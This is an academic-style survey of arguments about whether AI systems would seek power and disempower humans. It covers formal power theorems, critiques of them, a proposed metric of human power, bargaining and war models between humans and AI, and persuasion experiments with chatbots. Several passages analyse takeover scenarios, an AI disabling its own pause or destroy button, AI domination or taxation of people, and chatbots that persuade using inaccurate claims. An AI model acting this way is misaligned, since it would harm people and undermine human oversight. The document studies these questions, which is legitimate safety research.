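POWER assigns a number to every state once someone has specified how likely the agent is to have each possible goal, so any two states can be ranked. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether any ranking could predict an agent's choices without that information. He considers only final outcomes, not rewards along the way. In any situation, an agent can choose from a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

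Two positions are easiest to compare when the first offers every lottery that the second does, plus others. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the first, since it can't do worse there and may do better. Tarsney calls goals "random" when every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent prefers. If the first position is better for every possible goal, as one with extra money or energy might be, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

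Survival usually fits this pattern. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which should have roughly the same result as being destroyed, but it can also do other things. Free information fits too, since the agent can ignore it. Gallow, another philosopher, had objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but points out that they also imply an agent may take risks or give things up to gain power.

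Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then the ranking can depend on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of control. If there are four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

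An agent that would be happy with any of the four outcomes except one should take the first option, which lets it rule out the bad outcome. The second option would give it a good outcome only 5 times in 6. An agent that likes only one of the four should take the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Ranking either option as more powerful would therefore predict one agent's choice but not the other's. Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please", and shows that no complete ranking of options can avoid the problem.

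Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have no reason to prefer any other position, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, unless the agent had to sacrifice a great deal to get it or already expected to do very well without it. But Tarsney thinks his results may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do if they operate in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and pursuing power rules out a quiet life.

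Power-seeking is therefore easiest to predict for an AI that has a good chance of dominating everyone else. Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on whether an AI would have that chance, and the general usefulness of power does not show whether it would.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad names three claims that arguments about power-seeking often conflate. Goal realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit adds that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. His example of the bank he would not rob illustrates how the first claim can be true without the second.

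The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about how agents get into a better position to achieve their goals, and Thorstad points out that this would be just as useful to an AI that wanted to save the whales. Resistance to shutdown becomes a serious danger only if the AI is already doing something terrible. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but Thorstad found little argument for this. Gallow has suggested that taking power from humans might even reduce an AI's options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

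One of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment about a place called Dreamland. Developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the AI counts sheep in different ways. It can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the earlier example, nine ways of counting sheep would give an agent POWER of 9/10, compared with 3/4 for three end states in the outside world.

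If this would work, developers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. If it wouldn't, that is probably because an intelligent agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and we can't infer much about whether an AI would avoid shutdown from the fact that models represent it as one state. The formula for POWER also depends on how states are counted. Describing one end state as two, and giving them independent rewards, raises POWER from 1/2 to 2/3 without changing anything in the world.

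Thorstad also doubts that counting reassigned rewards shows what agents are likely to want. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most reassignments of his values would favour one of the many other ways he could harm her, but that does not mean he was likely to have such values. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's training assigns values at random. Turner has since criticised his own earlier assumptions on related grounds. In a note added to Stavrianos's article, he warns against treating the rewards used in training as the goals of the resulting AI.

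Tarsney wrote partly in response to an earlier version of this critique, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He agreed that the existing theorems made quite specific assumptions about goals and environments, and his own framework avoids many of them. He also considered agents with scruples, and argued that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents might still choose power more often than not.

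Thorstad would presumably reply that we do know something about AI systems' goals, because developers train these systems on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be worrying enough. The two philosophers disagree less about the mathematics than about how much developers can rely on training, which a theorem about random goals can't settle.

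### A measure of human power

Turner and colleagues, Stavrianos and Tarsney all measure the power of an agent that might seek more of it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure the power of the humans around an AI, and propose that the AI should try to increase it. Their measure is roughly the number of goals a person could achieve if she chose to, given what she knows, how well she reasons and what other people do. For a person h in state s, it is

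W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

where Σ adds up the terms for every goal g that she might have. V(s, g) is the AI's estimate of the probability that she would achieve g if she tried, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham use 2.

The logarithm expresses power in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit, and someone who can choose among eight has three. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, can reach any one of four goals with probability 1/2. The sum is 4 × (1/2)², or 1, so her power is zero bits. She has more possible outcomes than the person with two certain ones, but much less control over which she gets.

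To estimate V, the AI needs a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning, and that she expects other people to follow social norms. She also assumes the AI will do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. The AI can therefore increase her power by making promises she can plan around, for instance by labelling its buttons. Her expectations about other people may be wrong, so the AI calculates her real chance of success from its own estimate of how they will behave.

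People who make mistakes can have too many options. In the model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the option she wants. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. She then picks correctly about 60 percent of the time and has about 1.1 bits of power. With twenty options, she would pick correctly only 28 percent of the time, and her power would fall to about 0.65 bits, roughly what she would have with two.

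The AI also has to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham chose a formula in which taking away a person's last choice between two certain outcomes cannot be offset by any gain in power for someone who already has that much. They tested the measure in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a human and the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

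The test was very limited because it involved only one human and one door, so she didn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham also identify some less welcome consequences of their measure. An AI might disable a button that would destroy it, or even one that would pause it, if it predicted that people would lose more power without its help than they gained from the button. It might let them hold false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve their goals. It might also gain more power than they did, for example by doing research that only it could understand. A person's score includes what she can do with the AI's help, so it may stay high while she becomes dependent on the AI. Heitzig and Potham suggest that developers could discourage this by making the AI plan for the possibility that it will break down.

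### How the measures compare with older ideas of power

Each of these measures resembles one or more of the ideas that social theorists have debated, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | Closest older idea | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's definition | Hobbes's means to future goods | The difference between having the means and being able to use them |
| Turner and colleagues' POWER, Tarsney's sets of lotteries | Morriss's view of power as an ability | Who has power over whom |
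| Lazar's ability to shape lives | Dahl's power-over, and Lukes's power to shape what people want | Foucault's power that nobody owns |
| Stead and Hobbs's ability to secure favoured outcomes | Weber's power despite resistance | Harm that the powerful cause without intending it, as with Lukes's drug company |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power | Morriss's ability, limited by knowledge and by other people | Arendt's power of people acting together |

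Tarsney illustrates the contrast between power-to and power-over with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are all so deferential that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order by Tarsney's definition, but perhaps none by Weber's, because each would give way as soon as someone resisted.

Heitzig and Potham's measure counts every goal a person might have. The resident of Gary who did not mind the smoke would therefore still lack the power to get clean air if she could not get it by trying. Using the measure does not require deciding what her real interests are. But it would not show whether US Steel had influenced what she wanted, which was Lukes's main concern.

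It also misses what the residents could have done together. Heitzig and Potham assume that each person's goals are independent of everyone else's, so they measure what a resident could achieve while her neighbours pursued other goals. If no resident could clean the air alone, the measure counts none of them as able to do it, although together they might have passed a law. A researcher could instead treat the whole town as a single agent and calculate its POWER, but that would assume that the residents had already agreed on a plan. The real residents could have united, but only with time, effort and some trust in one another.

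## Whether power gained by AI is power lost by humans

Even an AI that became very powerful might leave people with as much power as before. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), Bales argues that the debate has concentrated on whether AI could gain power and neglected whether humans would then lose it. He assumes that AI systems seek power (which Thorstad disputes), get it, and have no concern for human welfare, and he asks what would then happen to people. He sets aside slower processes, such as AI making the world too complex for anyone to steer.

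### Three ways to lose power

Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment:

- Domination means being subject to someone's illegitimate power-over.
- Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, for instance to find food and shelter or form relationships.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses the influence it would otherwise have had over the course of civilisation.

The word "illegitimate" matters because some power-over is harmless. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their good. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though one sign is that its holder could use it against people's interests.

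Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, think that having such power over people is enough to dominate them. By that standard, AI systems that ran armies and economies would very probably dominate humans even if they never gave an order. Bales therefore focuses on the harder question of whether they would use their power.

Each kind of disempowerment can occur without the other two. Suppose an AI that controls the electricity grid forces everyone to label pictures for it for an hour a week, and otherwise leaves them alone. The AI dominates people, but they still live well and choose their own laws. Or suppose AI-run factories buy up a dry region's water and energy, with permission from a human government that wants the tax revenue. The residents can no longer make a decent life there, although no AI has told them what to do and humans still decide where civilisation is going.

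Bales illustrates disenfranchisement alone with a case in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People on Earth may flourish, but they have no say in most of what happens in the galaxy. Bales accepts that some readers will not call this disempowerment. The people on Earth have lost influence that they might have had later, but nothing that humans have today. It is therefore doubtful that the case satisfies Carlsmith's fifth premise, in which nearly all humans permanently lose power.

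Later writers do not always distinguish the three. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which cites Bales, describes one possible result of a takeover as a disenfranchisement that deprives everyone of the capacity to flourish. In Bales's terms, that is both disenfranchisement and incapacitation.

### An argument that uses "power" in two senses

A simple argument would connect AI's gain directly to humanity's loss:

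1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
3. Therefore others, probably including humans, will lose power.

Bales calls the first claim the dual nature of power. It is true of domination, because nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But it is false of power-to, because a researcher who cures cancer and gets rich can do more than she could before, and so can her patients.

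The second claim relies on instrumental convergence, which is about power-to. It gives an AI a reason to acquire money and technology whether or not anyone else ends up with less. The argument's conclusion does not follow, because "power" has to mean power-over in the first claim and power-to in the second. POWER as Turner and colleagues define it could rise for an AI and for every human at the same time.

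Bales thinks one could repair the argument by showing either that an AI would seek power over people as a means to its other goals, or that it would gain or use power-to at people's expense.

### Control of people as a means

An AI might want power over people to use their labour, for instance to build its data centres, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. But it could pay for the labour, and it could protect itself by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Neither would necessarily prevent anyone from living well.

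Whether an AI that paid wages would dominate its workers depends on how domination is defined. On one view Allen discusses, power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. On another, it isn't domination if the person does in fact benefit. The AI would be hiring people purely for its own ends, so it would dominate them on the first view but perhaps not on the second. Many human employers would also count as dominating their workers on the first view.

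Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on how broad the AI's goals are. Bales distinguishes narrowly scoped goals from broadly scoped ones, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system has a narrow goal if it only has to advise on one trade within the next minute, and a broad one if it has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. If it pursued the broad goal as far as possible, it could use every extra hour of human work, and even minor interference would count as a threat. It would also have reason to direct civilisation's resources to the same goal. A system that only had to advise on one trade would have no use for the extra work or resources, and no need to prevent minor interference.

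Narrow goals do not completely remove the danger. If taking over were very easy, many systems with modest aims might agree to do it together and divide the results. Many small demands for resources could also add up. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop broad goals, and he guesses that they will not seek power insatiably. A defender of the takeover argument can reply that it requires only some of them to do so. Companies want AI that can carry out long projects, although a long project can still have a limited aim.

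Controlling people is also worthwhile only for an AI within a certain range of ability. A weak AI could not do it, while a very strong one would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human resistance. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, similarly divide AI systems into low-, moderate- and high-power. They expect the middle range to be wide, because human work might remain valuable to AI long after AI surpasses human abilities.

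If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this zone. An AI could also be strong in one respect and weak in another, for instance very good at hacking but without robots to repair its power stations. But Bales points out that the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need it. The danger might also be temporary, if an AI controlled people for a few years and then lost interest in them. A defender could reply that the need to prevent threats might last longer than the need for labour, because people who could no longer hurt the AI themselves might still build another AI that could.

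### Force and trade

The argument for domination is simplest if force is the best way for an AI to get labour and safety. Bales doubts that it always would be. Countries often trade for what they could try to seize, because even the winner of a war suffers losses. People under attack might try to shut the AI down, with help from AI systems they still controlled. And if people are dangerous enough that an AI wants to control them, attacking them may be too risky.

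*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2026) applies a standard model of war to this choice. Two sides dispute a pot of resources, and war would destroy part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gave each more than 0.4, such as an even split.

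Peace can still leave the weaker side with very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 percent of the resources at stake. By fighting, the AI can expect to get about 98 percent and humans about 1 percent. Both sides would prefer a deal to war only if it left humans with between about 1 and 2 percent. Humans could therefore lose almost everything even if the AI would do better by bargaining than by fighting, as long as it could credibly threaten war.

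Goldstein thinks that war between humans and AI is a serious risk even though a bargain would be better for both, because the two sides may disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over and each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of victory, each expects to get 56 percent of the original total by fighting, and no division can give both of them that much. Such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The sides may also be unable to trust each other. Humans who expect the AI to grow stronger have little reason to believe it will keep to today's terms, so they may attack while they can, and the AI may attack first because it expects this. Some deals would themselves change the balance of power, such as one in which the AI accepts an off switch. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power.

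Salib and Goldstein start from a bleaker premise, which is that the law treats AI systems as property. Owners may retrain or delete their systems at will, and governments will help the owners do it. In their model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack, even though each would get more if neither did.

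They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. Courts could enforce many small contracts, though not a single great contract not to fight, and the value of continued trade might come to exceed the gains from an attack. The result depends on the payoffs they chose, which assume that attackers have the advantage. They acknowledge that the payoffs could differ. In some games, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it.

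An AI strong enough to ignore human courts would have other options, including one between trade and plunder. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that wants what people produce and that they can neither punish nor escape. If it takes everything, they will produce less in future. If it takes only part, like a tax, they will keep working. It does better by taxing them when

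δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

- S is what it gets by taking everything in the first period.
- s is what it gets in each later period after doing so.
- T is what it gets in every period by taxing.
- δ (delta) is the value it puts on a gain one period later, as a fraction of the same gain now.

When S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60, the AI will tax people if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also argues that if people could move between rival AIs, each AI would have to limit how much it took from people to keep them from leaving.

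Thompson offers this as a reason to think a superintelligent AI would not destroy humanity. But an AI that taxed people for its own purposes, without their consent, would be dominating them, and he says similar reasoning would apply if it enslaved them. In his model, an AI that powerful never trades, because it always gains more by taxing.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

Taxing people is profitable only if they produce something the AI wants. The usual reason to think they would is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others and spending the time on more valuable ones. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains why this may not protect people. Suppose a woman's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, but the land and energy that keep her alive would be worth $50. The AI would gain more by trading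 with her than by ignoring her, but it would gain the most by taking the land and energy.

The second repair of the argument does not require the AI to control anyone, so it does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. Bales notes that an AI can deprive people of resources by stealing them or by getting to a limited supply first. It can also make the world less habitable as a side effect of its projects. A defender can therefore accept that a very capable AI would have no reason to dominate people, but reply that it would also have no reason to preserve what they need. In the extreme version, which Bales quotes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI could use even the atoms in human bodies.

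Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates how much people would have to contribute for trade to protect them. An AI that does not care about people will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without their cooperation. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people would need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before AI. Trade could secure that share only while the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without their cooperation. If the AI no longer needed people at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output in a conflict to secure the same share.

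An AI that depended completely on people might still leave them worse off than before if it had most of the bargaining power and they would suffer when negotiations failed. Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but the model does not prove this.

An AI that doesn't need people could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. That again depends on how broad its goals are. An AI with a limited goal might have enough without taking people's farmland, but one with an unlimited goal could always use more resources.

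The AI might also leave people enough because it cared about them to some extent. Mohseni represents this by a weight α (alpha) between 0, for an AI that cares only about its own goal, and 1, for one that cares only about human welfare. If the AI needs nobody and has all the bargaining power, the model's main example requires α to be above

κ/(κ + s/e)

κ (kappa) is how much the AI can achieve with all the resources, s is now how productive resources are in human hands, and e is about 2.718. If κ and s are both 10, the threshold is 0.73. If κ rises to 1,000 and s stays at 10, the threshold rises to 0.996. If s also rises to 1,000, the threshold is still 0.73. The exact figures depend on the units, but they show that an AI would have to care more about people if its ability to use resources grew faster than theirs.

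Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to stop harming them, but they would probably have nothing to pay with if the AI had no use for anything they owned. They could perhaps threaten it instead. Bales describes a future in which humans have weapons that would survive a first strike and could do the AI more damage than Earth's resources are worth. The AI might then leave Earth to humans and take the rest of the galaxy, so that they were disenfranchised but neither dominated nor incapacitated. This would last only if the damage humans could do kept pace with the AI's growth.

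## Whether intelligence brings power

Scenarios in which an AI taxes people, bargains with them or takes their land assume that it is already powerful. Patel, a podcaster and writer on AI, doubts that greater intelligence alone would make it so. His May 2026 essay grew out of a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

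If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel argues that their power comes from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work with them. Games like Diplomacy and Go mislead us because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and thinks this more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. He does not deny that AI could seek power, or that software could have Trump's skills and drives, but he claims that training AI to do valuable work such as coding does little to make it powerful.

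### What the Stalin example shows

Stalin ranks as the most intelligent person only if we judge people by what they achieved from the positions they held. A formal definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoids this problem by averaging an agent's performance over many environments, in most of which Stalin would not have had a secret police. A fair comparison between Stalin and a physicist would give both the same office or no office.

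But Stalin was a cobbler's son who had to defeat better-known rivals to win control of the Soviet state. To do that, he had to plan and predict other people's behavior well, which are cognitive abilities even though physics exams don't test them. Patel's choice between intelligence as power and intelligence as abstract reasoning therefore leaves out a third possibility, a broad cognitive ability that includes social skill and doesn't depend on the agent's position. Arguments about AI takeover rely on this sense of intelligence, and the question is how much power it brings.

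### Clever people and powerful people

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives some evidence that intelligence does not bring much power. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than the people they represent, and Mensa is not a major force in the world. She also observes that people who become rich and famous through their minds are more often writers, actors or comedians, who display their cleverness, than scientists or engineers, who use it to make decisions about the world. She acknowledges that this may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few stars.

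Intelligence could still matter a good deal given these facts. Suppose that in a country of a million people, intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, which is strong by the standards of social science. The most powerful person would then have an IQ of about 136 on average, and about 7,500 people would typically have a higher one. The most intelligent people would not be running the country, although intelligence would be one of the best predictors of who was. Charisma, ambition, family connections and luck would account for the rest of the variation in power.

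An AI might have several of these advantages at once. One reader, replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a system with a great physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for people, running as thousands of cooperating copies. Among humans, those talents usually belong to different people, so power tends to go to whoever is best able to direct the others. The reader adds that Trump has authority but little idea of what physics and technology would let him do with it. Patel had granted that software could have social skill. The disagreement is over whether developers would train for it. They have commercial reasons to, because companies will pay for systems that can sell and negotiate as well as for systems that can code.

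Another objection is that humans are all about equally intelligent, so we can learn little about the effect of a much larger difference by comparing them. Grace replies that human performance often varies enormously. In chess, about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best human players from the worst. By the Elo formula, the worst player could expect about one point from 100,000 games against the best. The gap between amateur play and random moves is similar, perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the human range.

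This does not fully answer the objection. Chess ratings reflect years of practice as well as intelligence, so they probably exaggerate how much people differ in underlying ability. Grace also compares the human range with the space below it, while the objection concerns how much room there is above it, which depends on the task. Nobody can do better at noughts and crosses than a careful adult, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. But struggles for power are contests, and a small lead may be enough to win a contest. The lead may not last if the other side has AI too. Grace describes one future in which brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defence lawyers and the balance between them does not change. But that scenario assumes there is little room to improve on human performance, and Grace guesses there is a lot.

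### Humans and other animals

Introductions to AI risk often argue that humans rule the other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent would rule humans. If intelligence generally brought power over other species, elephants should rule gnats, but Grace sees no sense in which they do. The argument could still hold if intelligence brings this power only above some level that humans alone have reached, but its proponents would then need to explain what happens at that level.

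The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a rival explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans owe their success mainly to culture, which lets each generation learn what earlier ones discovered and add to it. His evidence includes lost explorers such as Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate a local plant called nardoo but probably did not prepare it as the local people did, so it may have harmed them. They lacked the knowledge that the local people had grown up with, though they were no less intelligent.

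Grace makes a similar point by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from other people's discoveries, and from banks and messaging systems that let him deal with millions of strangers. Grace suggests that a human-level mind on its own achieves almost nothing, perhaps a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes.

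Culture still depends on intelligence, because someone has to make the discoveries and others have to be able to learn them. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, yet they accumulate very little knowledge. Henrich cites tests in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. If the decisive human advantage is a talent for learning from others, it is still cognitive, but much more specific than people usually assume when they compare humans with animals.

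The cultural explanation makes a moderately superhuman AI look less formidable. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists who ever lived, worked on it. Grace concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to design better weapons than such a project could. An AI twice as clever as anyone else could buy a larger share of society's existing technology, but its technology would not be twice as good.

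She allows an exception for fields where progress depends on the best few minds. If the hardest mathematical problems that anyone can solve are at level 9, the first AI to solve one at level 10 has overtaken both the best mathematician and human society as a whole at once. AI has since solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve. Taking power is probably more like the Manhattan Project than like proving a theorem, since it involves factories, money and many other people. But parts of it, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, may depend on a single insight.

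An AI also starts out with much of human culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes large models as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and the models can draw on the same information. Grace guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing it and at coordinating. But some knowledge is not written down. People pick it up by copying habits, or it is built into a factory that even the owner could not fully describe. Whether an AI could use the rest of what society offers depends on whether people let it own property, hold a job or take part in politics. If its owners keep the proceeds of its work, it may contribute a great deal to society and gain no resources of its own.

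### Nations, firms and offices

Patel also thinks intelligence works mainly through groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel generalises from this using the work of the economist Garett Jones, who argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that average IQ matters much more to a nation's prosperity than individual IQ matters to a person's income. He thinks this is because clever people benefit those around them by cooperating more, saving more and making one another more productive.

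The contrast between the two correlations is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose that each extra point of IQ raised a person's income by 1 percent and did nothing for anyone else, and that luck accounted for most of the remaining differences. The correlation between IQ and income would be modest among individuals, but it could be close to perfect among nations, because luck would average out over millions of people. To show that clever people benefit their neighbours, Jones needs evidence that an extra point of average IQ raises national income by a larger percentage than an extra point raises a person's own income. National figures do suggest this, but some of the causation runs from wealth to IQ, because richer countries have better schools, nutrition and health care, all of which raise test scores. Critics have also objected that the best-known national IQ figures, compiled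 by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, rest on small and unrepresentative samples in many poor countries. Patel's argument doesn't need these figures, because the space shuttle and the semiconductor are enough to show that organised groups achieve things no individual could.

His automated firms would be groups of this kind. But a firm usually beats its competitors partly by making better decisions about prices, suppliers and products, so outcompeting people is not so different from outthinking them, though it is slower and gives rivals and regulators time to respond. Grace notes that the standard argument for AI catastrophe also seems to apply to companies, which have goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet have not taken over the world. One possible reason is that companies consist of people, who can restrain them. A fully automated firm would lack that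 restraint. Its owners would receive its gains for as long as they could control it, so a few humans might become more powerful before any AI did.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power and make a broader version of Patel's point. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and attribute most of humanity's power to knowledge and tools, since human biology has changed little since ancient times. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. Institutions can be very slow to change, even when the technology is ready and the drawbacks of delay are obvious. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

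Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied that human abilities are nowhere near a natural limit. He argued that evolution on the African savanna did not select people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they forecast as well as anything could. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never treated human ability as fixed by biology. They said people can do more with better tools, including AI, so progress in AI often improves human abilities as well as AI's.

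This works only while the human contributes something to the partnership. In chess, teams of people and computers used to beat computers playing alone, until the programs became so strong that the human had nothing to add. The external limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe also depend partly on people's choices. They write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it, which is a recommendation as well as a description. A bank that requires a manager to approve every large payment has limited what its AI can do, but it can drop the requirement if the approvals become inconvenient.

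Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that large models are like markets and bureaucracies, not agents in the making. Markets and bureaucracies organise relations among people by simplifying a complicated world. Any such simplification leaves things out, which can shift power from one group to another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how. The elevator owners could profit without being cleverer than the farmers because they did the mixing.

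Farrell and Shalizi use the same approach to question whether AI would let rulers govern without the friction of human officials. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier have argued that artificial general intelligence could overcome many of the limits on human attention and judgement that hold bureaucracies back. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that have no common measure. America's War Production Board had to weigh military against civilian needs in the 1940s, and no amount of intelligence could have calculated the right answer. Rulers also depend on information from people who have their own interests. When Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, officials manipulated the statistics. If the leaders turned to AI-written reports, officials would have reason to manipulate the documents the AI read. Farrell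 and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect.

The examples are more convincing about an AI that serves a government than about one that pursues its own ends. Developers already run large models as agents that work towards assigned goals, however the underlying technology is best described. An agent that cared about only one goal would not have to weigh it fairly against other people's goals. False records could still mislead it, as they mislead rulers, and it would need people to carry out its plans until machines could.

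### Persuasion as a test

Persuasion is one way a capable AI could gain influence without already having money or office, and researchers can measure it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues and produced 76,977 responses. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

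Across conditions, the chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of these conversations remained. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

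They also compared different ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasiveness (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of an August 2024 version | 3.5 |
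| Giving the chatbot information about the participant | 0.4 |

Of these, computing power comes closest to measuring general capability, and its effect was modest. Among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. This fits Patel's view that getting better at one kind of work does not automatically bring influence over people. But persuasive skill was easy to add. Choosing replies with the second model raised a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

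The chatbots seem to have persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, while techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

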